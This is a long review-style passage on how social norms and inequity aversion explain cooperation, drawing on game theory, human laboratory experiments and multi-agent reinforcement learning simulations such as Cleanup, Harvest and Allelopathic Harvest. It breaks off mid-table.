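A shared norm can help strangers coordinate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out Lewis's full definition of a convention, which also requires common knowledge. Everyone must know that the others follow the convention, know that everyone else knows this, and so on. If A knows that the rule is to go to the Bach concert but doubts that B knows it, A may still go to the wrong concert.

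In *Social norms as choreography*, Gintis (2010) compares a norm to a choreographer who tells each player which move to make. In his example of traffic lights, a driver who sees green expects the cross traffic to see red, so both drivers do well by obeying. The lights are not part of the original game between two drivers at a crossing, and adding them lets the drivers coordinate in a way they could not by choosing independently. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium, in which nobody gains by ignoring the signal as long as the others follow it.

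In Bach or Stravinsky, the players could use a coin toss that both can see to choose a concert. If heads means Bach and tails means Stravinsky, each player's expected payoff is 2.5. But the payoffs are still unequal after each toss, so a player with an α above 2 would refuse to follow the coin whenever it favored the other player, unless the players compared their earnings over many tosses.

A small norm-compliance reward can be enough in these games. If a driver has no idea which side the other will choose, any penalty φ for driving on the left, however small, makes the right the better choice, and two such drivers with the same penalty will both drive on the right. In Bach or Stravinsky, suppose the norm is to choose Bach and B thinks A is equally likely to go to either concert. Choosing Bach yields B 1 on average and choosing Stravinsky yields 1.5 − φ, so B complies if φ is above 0.5.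 Once B is confident that A will choose Bach, B needs no penalty, because complying yields 2 and refusing yields 0. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, φ had to reach 2 even if the other player was certain to cooperate.

The same reasoning explains how a poor norm can last. Gintis gives the example of a couple who follow the rule that the man always decides where to go. The rule works, since each knows where the other will be, but it favors the man every time. The woman still has no reason to break it alone. In the game above, the disadvantaged player earns 2 at the other's favorite concert. Without a norm, if both mix their choices so that neither can gain by changing, they miss each other 52 percent of the time and each earns only 1.2 on average. An unfair convention can therefore be better for both players than no convention, even though one of them would do better under another convention.

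Norms can solve a coordination problem without being good in any other way. In simulations by Vinitsky and colleagues, agents that learn norms from sanctions sometimes settle on a berry color that none of them prefers.

Gintis's account also has limits as a guide for building agents. It assumes that players share the same beliefs about how the situation works, which agents from different developers may not. It also needs something besides self-interest when players have private reasons to disobey. Gintis gives the example of police officers who are rewarded for reporting crimes but may be tempted not to when the offender offers a bribe or belongs to their own ethnic group. An officer will report every crime only if the reward plus the officer's own commitment to honesty outweighs the largest of these temptations. Lahno (2016), in *Norms as Equilibria*, objects more broadly that theories that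 treat norms as devices for choosing an equilibrium cannot fully explain why people feel bound by norms. A designer can supply that motive as a reward term, but has to take the agent's temptations into account when setting its size.

### Choosing a color in Allelopathic Harvest

Agents in a larger world must first discover which conventions are possible. *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* (Köster, McKee and colleagues, 2020) studies this with a berry-planting game called Allelopathic Harvest, in which 24 agents share a field of 685 berry plants, 137 in each of five colors. An agent receives a reward of 2 for eating a berry of its favorite color and 1 for eating any other.

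All berries start unripe, and agents can eat only ripe ones. The chance that a berry ripens rises steeply with the number of plants of the same color, so a field of one color produces far more food than a mixed one. An agent can recolor unripe berries with a planting beam, but this takes time it could spend eating. It can also zap a rival, removing it from play for 200 of the episode's 8,000 steps. The agents had no intrinsic reward for fairness or for following norms, and began training with no knowledge of the rules.

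This creates two problems. The start-up problem is that, in a mixed field, one agent's planting achieves little unless many others plant the same color, so each has little reason to begin. The free-rider problem is that, once one color is common, each agent gains more by eating than by planting and would rather leave the remaining work to others. Köster and colleagues separated the two problems by changing the agents' tastes and the starting field.

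| Field at the start | Agents' tastes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One color | All prefer that color | Highest consumption |
| One color | Four groups with different favorites | Highest consumption, with no planting or zapping |
| Five colors | All prefer the same color | Lower consumption, because agents free-ride |
| Five colors | Four groups with different favorites | Lowest consumption, because agents free-ride and also fail to agree on a color |

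Differences in taste did no harm when the group already had a convention. The agents left the yellow field yellow, even in a run where all of them preferred red. When they had to create a convention, even agents with identical tastes didn't make the whole field one color. Once one color covered about 58 percent of the field, planting more of it was no longer worth an agent's time, although everyone would have gained from a single-color field.

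A large group with a shared taste could overcome the start-up problem. Köster and colleagues varied how many agents preferred yellow and split the rest among three other colors. In some runs, one color spread and the agents ate well, while in others no color got far ahead. All seven high-consumption runs had a large yellow group, but some runs with a large yellow group still failed. A color did not always need majority support to spread. In a longer run with groups of 11, 5, 4 and 4, each group first planted its own favorite. The blue group and later the yellow group then switched to red, the favorite of the 11, and the agents spent less time undoing one another's work.

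Features unrelated to fairness also determined which color won. When four equal groups competed and one color was brighter than the others, the bright color spread. A small group could shift the population toward its favorite color if that color gave its members a very large reward. Groups whose members all had equally strong preferences did better than groups with a few especially keen members, although Köster and colleagues had expected the keen members to help a group get started.

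These agents established a color more thoroughly when the researchers disabled the zapping beam, which the agents could use to punish each other. They could also use the beam to drive rivals away from berries, and they had no shared rule about whom to zap, so a zap was a poor signal of which color the group favored.

The agents were also slow to use new information about the group. In one experiment, the researchers drew the 24 players for each episode at random from 12 trained networks, so the most common taste varied between episodes. The agents could have done better by adopting a different color each time, but they didn't learn to.

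Köster and colleagues did not test inequity aversion. It might reduce free-riding, because an agent that only eats will often earn more than agents that spend time planting. But it would not determine which color the agents plant. In a mostly red field, agents that preferred blue would earn half as much per berry as those that preferred red, and an envy penalty would give them a further reason to resist planting red.

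### When agents disagree about what is fair

So far the two concerts have had mirror-image payoffs, so neither is fairer. Stastny and colleagues also consider a version in which Bach gives A 4 and B 1, Stravinsky gives each of them 2, and a mismatch gives both 0. Here inequity aversion can select a convention. If B's envy weight is above 1/3, B prefers a mismatch to Bach, and A does best by joining B at Stravinsky. The pair then gets a total of 4 instead of the 5 they would get at Bach.

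Whether that is the right choice depends on the standard of fairness. Bach gives the higher total payoff, while Stravinsky is better for the worse-off player. A fair coin toss between the concerts gives A an average of 3 and B an average of 1.5, which maximizes the product of their average payoffs, another well-known standard. All three standards are impartial, because none would change if the players swapped names, so two well-meaning designers could choose different ones.

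Stastny and colleagues tested this in a grid world where a red and a blue agent collect coins. Some coins require both agents to step on them together and benefit one agent more than the other. Other coins benefit only the agent of the matching color. The pair earns the most in total by always taking the joint coins. A standard that also penalizes inequality allows the disadvantaged agent to take some coins for itself.

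Each agent learned a cooperative policy based on its designer's standard and a punishment policy to use when its partner seemed to defect. The researchers then paired agents that had trained separately. On their scale, 0 means cooperation failed completely and 1 is the best possible result by at least one of the standards. Two agents that maximized the total scored 0.82, and two inequity-averse agents scored 0.95, but a mixed pair scored 0.12.

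With the standards swapped between the two positions, however, the score was 0.92. This is probably because the agents conflict only when the disadvantaged one is inequity-averse. It takes a coin for itself, which it regards as fair, and its partner treats this as defection and punishes it. An inequity-averse agent in the advantaged position would tolerate its partner taking a coin this way, but the partner never does.

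The researchers also built flexible agents, which accept either standard. Before punishing a partner, a flexible agent checks whether the partner is just following a different standard. If so, it picks again at random from the standards it accepts. Replacing the inequity-averse agent in the worst pairing with a flexible one raised the score from 0.12 to 0.69, and two flexible agents scored 0.91. But a flexible agent that meets a stubborn one ends up following the stubborn agent's standard. Designers therefore have a reason to make their agents stubborn if they expect others to be flexible. If they all do so, their agents will fail to cooperate.

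## Experiments with people: preferences over outcomes or respect for norms

Inequity aversion and norm-dependent utility often lead to the same behavior, so it is hard to find out which one people act on. A designer therefore cannot easily use human behavior to choose between them.

The dictator game is a simple example. One person, the dictator, receives $10 and decides how much to give to a stranger, who has no say. Each dollar she gives costs her $1 and narrows the gap between them by $2, so under Fehr and Schmidt's formula she gives half if her guilt weight β is above 0.5. She would also give half if she thought people ought to share equally and her dislike of breaking norms was strong enough. Equal splits fit both explanations no matter how many we observe, which economists call an identification problem.

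To get around it, an experiment has to change one possible cause and hold the other fixed. Researchers can keep the payoffs the same and change what people consider appropriate, or do the reverse. They can also remove other people's payoffs from the choice and see whether anyone still obeys a rule. In the first two designs, researchers need to measure the norm separately from the behavior it is supposed to explain.

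### The same payoffs under different norms

Krupka and Weber (2008), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, devised a measure of social norms. They described a situation to 115 raters and asked how socially appropriate each possible action was, on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate." They then picked one action at random and paid a rater $5 if her answer matched the most common answer in her session. This made the task a coordination game, in which the obvious way to match the others was to report what everyone knows the group approves of, even if the rater disagreed.

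Raters could coordinate on something else, such as what people usually do. Krupka and Weber cite a partial check from their work with Rachel Croson on tipping and punctuality. Foreign students in the United States gave different ratings when they had to match American students than when they had to match people from their home country, and the differences agreed with outside evidence about the two countries' norms.

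Krupka and Weber used the method on two versions of the dictator game. In the standard version, the dictator starts with $10 and the other person with nothing. In the "bully" version, both start with $5, and the dictator can give up to $5 or take up to $5. Both versions allow the same eleven final divisions, so a theory based only on final payoffs predicts the same choices in each.

The raters considered an equal split the most appropriate choice in both versions, and they considered it very inappropriate to leave the other person with nothing. They disagreed about the divisions in between. Most raters called it somewhat appropriate to end up with $6 by giving away $4, but when the same division came from taking $1, the most common rating was "somewhat inappropriate."

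These ratings imply that the same dictator could behave differently in the two games. On a scale from −1 to 1, keeping $9 scored 1.61 points below an equal split in the standard game and 1.80 points below it in the bully game. Suppose a dictator is choosing between these two divisions and values each rating point at γ dollars. Keeping $9 gains her $4, so she shares equally if γ is above 2.48 in the standard game or above 2.22 in the bully game. A dictator with a γ of 2.3 would keep the $9 in the standard game and share equally in the bully game.

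Krupka and Weber then had 91 other people play one of the two versions for cash. They left out the few dictators who gave away more than half. Of the rest, 6 of 33 (18 percent) split the money equally in the standard game and 18 of 49 (37 percent) did so in the bully game. They report this difference as significant at the 1 percent level, although a simple comparison of the two shares gives a p-value of about 0.07. They also predicted that dictators who did not share equally would be more likely to take everything in the bully game. In that game 52 percent did, compared with 41 percent in the standard game, but this is weak evidence with samples of about 30.

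The ratings also help explain some puzzling results from earlier experiments. In each case below, the dictator ends up with $10 and the other person gets nothing from the game.

| What the dictator does | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Keeps all $10 in the standard game | −0.86 |
| Keeps all $10 when she could also have taken up to $2 of the other person's participation fee | −0.45 |
| Declines to play, so the other person never learns of the game | 0.08 |

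In an experiment by Lazear and colleagues, average giving fell from €1.87 to €0.58 when dictators could decline to play, and 72 percent declined. An inequity-averse dictator who shares in the standard game should share here too, because declining creates as large a gap between the payoffs as playing and keeping everything.

A third puzzle comes from Dana, Weber and Kuang. Dictators could choose $6 for themselves and $1 for the other person, or $5 for each, and 74 percent chose the equal payoffs. In another version, dictators knew their own payoffs but had to click a button to see the other person's. Clicking was free, yet 44 percent did not look, and almost all of them took the $6. Raters gave the selfish choice −0.66 when the dictator knew how it affected the other person and 0.19 when the dictator had not looked.

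A preference over final payoffs alone can't easily explain these results, but a constant dislike of inequality could still operate alongside a norm that varies. The bully result could also arise because people compare payoffs with what each person started with. They might then treat taking a dollar as worse than failing to give one, without thinking about what others approve of. For the earlier experiments, Krupka and Weber knew what the dictators had done before they collected the ratings, so those comparisons only explain the choices after the fact.

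### Obeying a rule that helps nobody

Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2015), in *Norms Make Preferences Social*, gave participants a choice that involved no other people. Each participant guided a stick figure past five red traffic lights on a screen. The figure stopped at each light, which turned green after five seconds, but the participant could press a button to walk on at any time. Participants started with €8 and lost €0.08 per second, so waiting at every light cost about €2. The instructions included the sentence "The rule is to wait at each stop light until it turns green." There was no traffic and no penalty for breaking the rule.

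Most participants (62.5 percent) waited at all five red lights, although inequity aversion and altruism both predict that everyone will walk through them, because waiting benefits nobody. When the researchers removed the sentence stating the rule, only 12.5 percent waited at all five, so most of the obedience came from the stated rule rather than from habits about traffic lights.

The researchers used waiting time as a measure of how much a person minds breaking norms in general, and compared it with behavior in four games. In the main one, a public goods game, four people each received 50 tokens per round for ten rounds and chose how many to put in a common pot. The experimenters doubled the pot and divided it equally, so each contributed token returned half a token to each member. Each person earned more by contributing nothing, but the group would have doubled its earnings if everyone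 had contributed everything.

Kimbrough and Vostroknutov grouped participants by waiting time without telling them. In each set of eight, the four who had waited longest formed one group (the rule-followers) and the other four formed another (the rule-breakers). Both kinds of group began by contributing 58 percent of their tokens, but by the tenth round the rule-followers were contributing 64 percent and the rule-breakers 29 percent. In groups formed without regard to waiting time, contributions fell from 60 percent to a little over 40.

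In these unsorted groups, people who had waited longer at the lights contributed no more than anyone else. The waiting task therefore does not seem to measure plain generosity, which would have raised contributions in any group. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov conclude that the norm is to contribute as long as others do, so rule-followers keep cooperating only when they are grouped together. People who had waited longer responded somewhat more to others' contributions in the previous round, though this result was only marginally significant (p = 0.078). A separate group of raters, using Krupka and Weber's method, also judged keeping one's tokens more acceptable when the others had contributed little.

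This argument works better against altruism than against inequity aversion, which also makes people's contributions depend on what others contribute. In this game, a person with a guilt weight of at least 0.5 is willing to match the others if they all contribute equally, and no inequity-averse person wants to contribute alone. If people who obey rules also tend to feel more guilt about being ahead, sorting by obedience would produce the same pattern. Inequity aversion can't explain why people waited, but it could explain what those who waited did next.

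Results from the other three games were weaker:

- **Dictator game.** Among 67 dictators, longer waiting went with larger gifts, but the correlation was only 0.19 (p = 0.06).
- **Trust game.** One player sends money, which the experimenters triple, and the other decides how much to return. Rule-followers returned a larger share but sent no more.
- **Ultimatum game.** A proposer offers a division of €16, and both players get nothing if the responder rejects it. Offers did not differ significantly. The tenth of responders who had waited longest demanded at least €5 on average and the tenth who had waited least demanded €2, but there were only seven people in each group.

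Rule-breaking and rule-following proposers did not differ in their offers. Even the rule-breakers offered more than the most obedient dictators gave, presumably because they feared rejection. A selfish person facing a responder who enforces a norm can behave just like someone who respects it.

Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2012), in *Rules, Rule-Following, and Cooperation*, describe the same sorting procedure and nearly identical contributions. The paper appears to be an earlier account of the same experiment, so it doesn't count as a replication. They also suggest that a group can learn which newcomers are likely to cooperate by imposing a pointless but costly rule, as some religious groups may do with rules about food and clothing.

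*A Portable Method of Eliciting Respect for Social Norms* (Kimbrough and Vostroknutov, 2018) uses a newer task that avoids traffic lights, since customs about those vary between countries. Participants earned 10 cents for each ball they put in a yellow bucket and 5 cents for each ball they put in a blue one, but the rule in the instructions was to use the blue one. Across 1,090 people in five countries, some followed the rule with every ball, some with none, and many were in between. Among the 180 who also played a dictator game, those who followed the rule more often gave more, with a correlation of 0.31. This link is stronger than the one found with traffic lights, but it leaves most of the variation in giving unexplained. The correlation was 0.51 in the United States, 0.42 in the Netherlands and 0.06 in Canada.

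The same paper reveals a problem for the simplest norm models, which treat a person's sensitivity to norms as separate from what the norm is. Rule-breakers and rule-followers agreed that an equal split was best, but rule-breakers rated selfish divisions as less inappropriate. They may have adjusted their view of the norm to excuse themselves. If so, a researcher who sees someone act selfishly cannot easily tell whether that person cares little about the norm or believes it is lenient.

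*Why people follow rules* (Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, 2025) tested obedience in online experiments with about 14,000 people. Between 55 and 70 percent followed an arbitrary and costly rule even though they acted anonymously and breaking it harmed nobody. The best-supported finding in this literature is that many people will pay a little to follow a rule for its own sake. How far this explains their generosity toward others is less certain.

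### When payoffs predict better than norms

Gächter, Nosenzo and Sefton (2012), in *Peer Effects in Pro-Social Behavior*, compared the two motives directly and came to the opposite conclusion from Krupka and Weber. They used a gift-exchange game in which an employer first paid each of two employees 16 or 32. The first employee then chose an effort level from 1 to 4, and the second saw this choice before making her own. Each extra unit of effort cost an employee 5 and earned the employer 10. Neither employee's effort affected the other's pay.

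A selfish employee would always choose an effort of 1. But when both wages were high, the second employee's effort averaged 1.42 if her co-worker chose 1 and 2.07 if her co-worker chose 4. The researchers call this increase a peer effect, and inequity aversion can explain it.

If the co-worker has chosen an effort of 4, an extra unit of effort costs the second employee 5, cuts her lead over the employer by 15, and cuts her lead over her co-worker by 5. Averaged over the two other people, her guilt penalty falls by 10β, so the effort is worthwhile if β is at least 0.5. If the co-worker has chosen 1, the extra unit still cuts her lead over the employer by 15, but it puts her 5 behind her co-worker. It is then worthwhile only if 7.5β is at least 5 + 2.5α, which is impossible under Fehr and Schmidt's assumptions that envy is at least as strong as guilt and that β is below 1. An inequity-averse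 employee therefore works hard only if her co-worker does.

A norm can explain the peer effect just as well. Fifty-one raters, paid to match one another's ratings as in Krupka and Weber's method, judged low effort more acceptable when the co-worker had also made little effort. The researchers again could not tell from the behavior alone which motive caused it, but they now had a measure of each.

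The researchers estimated how much an option's payoff, its inequality and its appropriateness rating each affected the chance that an employee chose it. Adding either inequality or the ratings improved on a purely selfish model. When they included both, inequality kept its full effect and the ratings had none. With high wages, the inequality model predicted that average effort would rise from 1.31 to 2.03 as the co-worker's effort went from 1 to 4, which is close to what happened. The norm model predicted a rise from 1.41 to only 1.62.

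The researchers then changed the payoffs in a version called RANDOM. Only one employee's wage and effort counted, and the computer chose which one after both had decided. If the second employee's decision counted, her co-worker earned nothing from the game, regardless of the co-worker's effort. That effort could no longer affect any inequality that the second employee had the power to change, so inequity aversion predicts no peer effect. A new group of raters still thought she should work harder if her co-worker did. The table gives the figures for high wages.

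| | Co-worker's effort is 1 | Co-worker's effort is 4 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original game: actual effort | 1.42 | 2.07 | 0.65 |
| Original game: effort that raters found most appropriate | 3.02 | 3.92 | 0.90 |
| RANDOM: actual effort | 1.33 | 1.51 | 0.18 |
| RANDOM: effort that raters found most appropriate | 2.87 | 3.62 | 0.75 |

The norm hardly changed, but the peer effect shrank by more than two thirds and was no longer statistically significant. Krupka and Weber did the reverse, changing the norm while keeping the payoffs the same. In both cases, behavior changed with whatever the experimenters had altered.

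The result may understate how much norms matter. The researchers could calculate inequality exactly but had to estimate appropriateness from the average answers of about 50 people, in only 4 of the 16 possible situations. In a regression that includes both, measurement error usually makes a variable look less important than it is. The researchers also did not measure how much each employee cared about norms, which is the individual difference Kimbrough and Vostroknutov set out to measure.

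Inequity aversion also failed to explain why the share of employees who ever chose more than the minimum effort fell from 60 percent in the original game to 29 percent in RANDOM, since such effort requires a guilt weight of 0.5 in both. Gächter and colleagues suggest that some people may care about inequality in expected payoffs instead of final ones. They also found that no single set of weights fitted all their versions of the game, so even the better model did not describe a stable preference.

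### Following a lazy co-worker but not a hard-working one

In a later gift-exchange experiment, reported in *Peer effects and social preferences in voluntary cooperation*, Thöni and Gächter (2015) found a peer effect that inequity aversion mostly fails to explain. An employer paid two workers the same wage, and both workers simultaneously chose an effort level from 1 to 20. The experimenters then surprised them with a chance to revise. Of the 326 workers, 220 first learned their co-worker's choice, and the other 106 revised without this information.

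Only one worker's revision took effect, and the co-worker's original choice then stood, so the worker was responding to a choice that could no longer change. This solved a common problem in studying peers, where two people who influence each other may end up alike and researchers can't tell who influenced whom.

Workers who learned that their co-worker had made less effort cut their own effort by about 0.38 units for each unit of difference. Most of those who learned that their co-worker had made more effort kept their own effort the same, and the average increase of 0.04 units per unit of difference was not distinguishable from zero.

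Thöni and Gächter found that most of the leading models of altruism and inequity aversion, which are based on payoffs, predict that a worker will make less effort when her co-worker works harder. If she works because she wants the employer to earn more, a hard-working co-worker has already done part of the job. Thöni and Gächter also examined models of reciprocity, in which people repay kindness with kindness. Several of these predict no relationship between the two workers' efforts, because the co-worker has done nothing for the worker.

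The researchers tested the predictions by asking 110 of the informed workers what they expected their co-worker to do, and comparing each worker's revision of effort with the error in their guess. Effort rose by about 0.26 units for each unit by which the co-worker exceeded expectations, whereas most of the models predicted a fall of 0.57 to 0.98 units.

Fehr and Schmidt's theory does predict a positive relationship for one type of person. Someone who hates being behind will match a co-worker exactly, up to a point, and the same logic explained behaviour in the three-person firms of Gächter and colleagues. But only 14 of the 73 informed workers who revised their effort did so as the theory predicts for this type.

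Thöni and Gächter suggest three possible explanations: conformity, a wish for others' esteem, or a norm of reciprocity, with people inferring from their peers what it requires. They did not test these against one another. López-Pérez's model, in which breaking a norm is more shameful when others have complied, fits the workers who cut their effort after seeing a co-worker do little. The model also predicts that some low-effort workers would do more after seeing a co-worker work hard. They didn't, possibly because workers who start with low effort tend to care least about the norm and so feel little shame about breaking it.

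### When a preference is itself learned

The experiments so far treat a dislike of inequality as something people already have and a norm as something they learn from the group. An experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *eLife* makes that division less clear. Participants responded to unequal offers in a version of the ultimatum game on behalf of another person, the "teacher," whose preferences they had to learn. Some teachers wanted to reject offers that gave them more than the other player, though people rarely reject such offers for themselves. Participants who had learned from such a teacher later rejected more of these offers when their own money was at stake.

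A person who has changed in this way acts as if she had a higher guilt weight, but she changed by learning what somebody else approves of. Her rejections alone can't show whether she adopted a new preference or concluded that rejecting such offers is the proper thing to do.

Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2015) argue that every model of fairness assumes some agreement about what is fair, and that such models succeed when this assumption matches the norm people have in mind. On this view, preferences over outcomes and respect for norms are not fully separate, and inequity aversion is the special case in which the norm is equality. The RANDOM result is a problem for this argument because behavior changed while the measured norm stayed the same. They could reply that the raters had not captured the norm employees were following, but that would revive the old complaint that a norm can explain anything.

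### From human motives to artificial rewards

The evidence supports a mixture of preferences over outcomes and respect for norms. Many people will accept a lower payoff to follow a rule even when nobody else's payoff is affected, and many change how much they share when a choice is described differently but the money at stake stays the same. But some also respond to inequality in ways that the measured norm does not predict. The relative importance of the two motives is unknown and probably varies with the setting. Estimating it would require an experiment that varies payoffs and norms independently for the same people and measures each person's sensitivity to both.

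A designer choosing a reward needs to know how agents behave after learning from it. People's motives are only indirect evidence about this, so even a precise estimate of those motives would not be enough to determine which reward to use.

People also come to experiments having learned shared norms throughout their lives. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov note that most of their participants grew up in Western Europe, which probably made it easier for the rule-followers to agree on what cooperation required. A new reinforcement learning agent hasn't learned any norms, so at first a norm-compliance reward has none to enforce unless the designer specifies them.

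An agent that learns norms from people could also learn their excuses. Suppose a designer trained an agent on Krupka and Weber's ratings, in which taking the larger payoff is very inappropriate if the agent knows that doing so hurts someone, but mildly appropriate if the agent has not checked. If the weight on the norm were small enough, the agent would do best by never checking. A penalty computed from everyone's actual payoffs would remove that excuse, because it would apply whether or not the agent had checked.

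## Simulations with inequity-averse agents

Hughes and colleagues added Fehr and Schmidt's two penalties, guilt and envy, to agents' rewards in simulated worlds like Cleanup and Harvest. They found that guilt led agents to clean the river in Cleanup, while envy led them to punish overpicking in Harvest. Most later work on fairness rewards starts from their method.

### Comparing rewards that arrive at different times

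Fehr and Schmidt's formula compares payoffs once a game is over. In Harvest, agents eat apples at different times during an episode. If they compared only the rewards from the current step, each apple would put its eater ahead for that step, even if everyone ended up with the same number, and then drop out of the comparison. Comparing totals at the end would avoid this, but the penalty would come hundreds of steps after the behavior that caused it.

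Hughes and colleagues instead keep a running total for each agent, in which older rewards gradually fade:

$$e_j^t = \gamma\lambda\, e_j^{t-1} + r_j^t$$

Here $r_j^t$ is agent $j$'s extrinsic reward at step $t$, and $\gamma\lambda$ is the share of the old total that survives each step. The agent then learns from

$$u_i^t = r_i^t - \alpha_i B_i^t - \beta_i A_i^t$$

As in the earlier formula, $B_i^t$ and $A_i^t$ measure how far the agent is behind and ahead of its co-players, but they now compare the smoothed totals, and the penalties apply at every step. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) still uses this version as a standard baseline.

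*Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, sets the surviving share to 0.975, so an apple loses half its weight in about 27 steps. The table uses that value for two agents that start out equal, with α = 5 and β = 0.05.

| Step | What happens | A's total | B's total | A's penalty | B's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
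| 1 | A eats an apple | 1 | 0 | 0.05 (guilt) | 5 (envy) |
| 2 | Nobody eats | 0.975 | 0 | 0.049 (guilt) | 4.875 (envy) |
| 3 | B eats an apple | 0.951 | 1 | 0.25 (envy) | 0.002 (guilt) |

By step 3 each agent has eaten one apple, and their smoothed rewards are nearly equal. Without smoothing, A would count as a whole apple behind at that step and lose 5.

If B never eats, A's penalty starts at 0.05 and shrinks by 2.5 percent per step, so over a long episode it adds up to 2, twice the apple's value. Even if A discounts later penalties by 1 percent per step, the total is about 1.4. A guilt weight that looks negligible can therefore make eating a net loss when an agent's co-players do not catch up.

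### Guilt in Cleanup, envy in Harvest

The main experiments used groups of five agents that learned independently with A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic). This algorithm trains a policy alongside an estimate of the reward to expect from each situation, and makes actions that turn out better than the estimate more likely. Each agent trained in 24 copies of the world at once. Each hit with the fining beam reduced the sender's reward by 1 and the target's by 50.

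Hughes and colleagues checked that both worlds were social dilemmas by forcing some agents to cooperate or defect and comparing their earnings. In Harvest, they prevented some agents from picking in sparse patches. In Cleanup, they removed some agents' ability to clean and gave the rest a small share of the group's reward. Agents with no intrinsic reward failed to cooperate in either world.

When all five agents in Cleanup were guilt-averse, two of them became steady cleaners and the group's earnings rose sharply. This improvement required most of the group to be guilt-averse. Envy did not help, because envious agents can fine free-riders but the fines do not make cleaning more attractive.

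In Harvest, guilt produced only a small improvement and envy a much larger one. A single envious agent among five was enough to produce the larger improvement. It fined agents that picked too quickly, so the others learned to pick more slowly and the apples lasted longer. But the group lost a large part of the extra harvest to fines, much as people do in laboratory games where they can pay to punish one another.

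*Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) lists the best collective rewards from these experiments as 275 in Cleanup and 750 in Harvest. Wang and colleagues, who trained their agents differently, report about 0 in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest for agents without a social reward. A Harvest group gets a total of 400 by picking everything as fast as it can.

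Hughes and colleagues also tested the penalties in three small two-agent games modeled on the dictator game. Selfish agents never gave apples away or took them from others. Guilt-averse agents sometimes gave apples away, even when this could only reduce their own reward. Envious agents pressed a button that removed a richer agent's apples, although they gained none themselves. This willingness to make others worse off is useful in Harvest only because the agents that get ahead there tend to be the ones overpicking.

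### Why the penalty has to come early

An agent that strips a patch in Harvest gets its apples immediately. The resulting loss comes much later, when many other events have also affected the agent's reward, so the agent has trouble learning which action caused it. Reinforcement learning researchers call this the temporal credit assignment problem. Hughes and colleagues argue that inequity aversion provides an early warning, because a defector gets ahead of the others long before the resource runs out.

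In Cleanup, an agent that eats while others go without has a guilt penalty, and cleaning reduces it quickly because more apples then grow for the others. In Harvest, guilt is a noisier signal, since who is ahead at a given moment depends a lot on where the apples are. A fine for overpicking, by contrast, arrives when and where the agent overpicks.

The researchers tested this explanation by delaying the intrinsic reward. Guilt then stopped helping in Cleanup, and envy no longer led to effective policing in Harvest. If inequity aversion worked only by making defection less profitable overall, a modest delay should matter little, because the agent would still receive nearly the same total penalty. The result is good evidence that timing matters, but it does not show that the penalty has to concern inequality. A prompt penalty for picking in sparse patches might teach restraint just as well.

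A simple model in the paper's supplement suggests why guilt needs a large group of guilty agents and envy does not. Suppose that, in the short run, cooperating pays $c$ and defecting pays a larger amount $d$, and that a share $p$ of a large group cooperates. A guilty defector is ahead of that share by $d - c$, so its payoff falls to

$$d - \beta p\,(d - c)$$

Cooperating is better when $\beta p > 1$. Guilt can therefore sustain cooperation that is already common but cannot start it when it is rare. A β of 0.05 is far too small if agents compare only current rewards. With smoothing, a steady difference in earnings builds up to 40 times its per-step size, so the weight acts like a β of 2. Cooperating is then better once more than half the group cooperates.

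Policing has the opposite pattern. If defectors lose more to fines than cooperators do, and policing increases when defectors are common, cooperation is most advantageous when few agents cooperate. It can then spread from a low level, but it stops spreading before every agent cooperates. Hughes and colleagues argue that agents in Cleanup learn some cooperation early, which guilt can sustain, whereas agents in Harvest first learn to defect, so envious agents have defectors to punish. The model assumes that defectors receive most of the fines but does not explain how this happens. The assumption is plausible in Harvest, where avoiding the policing agent can mean leaving apples alone.

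### Large envy, small guilt

The best weights Hughes and colleagues found were α = 5 for envy and β = 0.05 for guilt, a hundredfold difference. This is surprising because only guilt helped in the Prisoner's Dilemma. However, agents in that game have no separate way to punish each other. In Harvest they do, and envy gives them a reason to punish even though it reduces their own reward.

The ratio still exaggerates the difference. As the trace shows, a guilt weight of 0.05 is enough to outweigh the value of an apple. Envy at α = 5 is very large. In a group of five, when one co-player eats an apple, an agent that was level with the others loses 1.25 in reward at once and up to 50 over time, so it can gain by giving up 1 to impose a fine that removes a lead of several apples.

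Fehr and Schmidt also expected envy to exceed guilt in people, but *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) argues that this pattern partly reflects experiments whose design keeps guilt from showing. Human estimates would be hard to use here anyway, because the effect of a weight depends on how quickly rewards fade. If the surviving share were 0.95 instead of 0.975, the total penalty for the same lead would be half as large.

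*Calibrating Artificial Guilt* (Mehta and Shah, 2026) tried to base the size of a guilt penalty on data from 40 participants who chose between a safe payoff and a lottery, sometimes for a partner as well. Mehta and Shah estimated how much more a partner's bad outcome lowered participants' happiness when the participants had made the choice themselves, which gave a weight of 1.118. Two agents then learned a similar task with a penalty for risky choices that left the partner with less than the lottery's average payoff. With the estimated weight, the agents chose the safe option 45.9 percent of the time, compared with 39.8 percent with a weight of 1 and 48.4 percent for people.

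This only weakly supports the method. The standard error of the weight was 7.39, so the data fit a weight of zero almost as well. An agent that tossed a coin would have come closer to the human rate than the calibrated agents did.

### Mixed groups and a retest

Hughes and colleagues call their guilt-averse agents "quite exploitable" because cooperation requires a group made up of them. A reviewer of the paper had raised the same worry about settings where the designer controls only some of the agents, and suggested reporting what each type earns in a mixed group. The paper's measures describe the group as a whole, so they show that cooperation needs widespread guilt but not how much a guilty agent loses to selfish ones. The formula limits this loss somewhat, because an agent that has fallen behind everyone else has no guilt penalty and so no added reason to keep cleaning for them.

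Wang and colleagues let the social part of the reward evolve instead of choosing it by hand, which provides evidence on whether such rewards would survive competition. When each agent had its own version, selected for that agent's earnings in randomly mixed groups, the evolved rewards were mostly selfish. They didn't improve results in Cleanup and improved them only a little in Harvest. When everyone in a group used the same version, selected for the group's total earnings, the agents did as well as those with hand-designed inequity aversion. Developers who each tune an agent for its own success might therefore remove the fairness term, even if they would all be better off keeping it.

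*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) retested the original method with a different learning algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimization), and agents that could see the whole map. The table shows average group reward per episode in Cleanup.

| Group size | Selfish agents | Inequity-averse agents |
|---|---|---|
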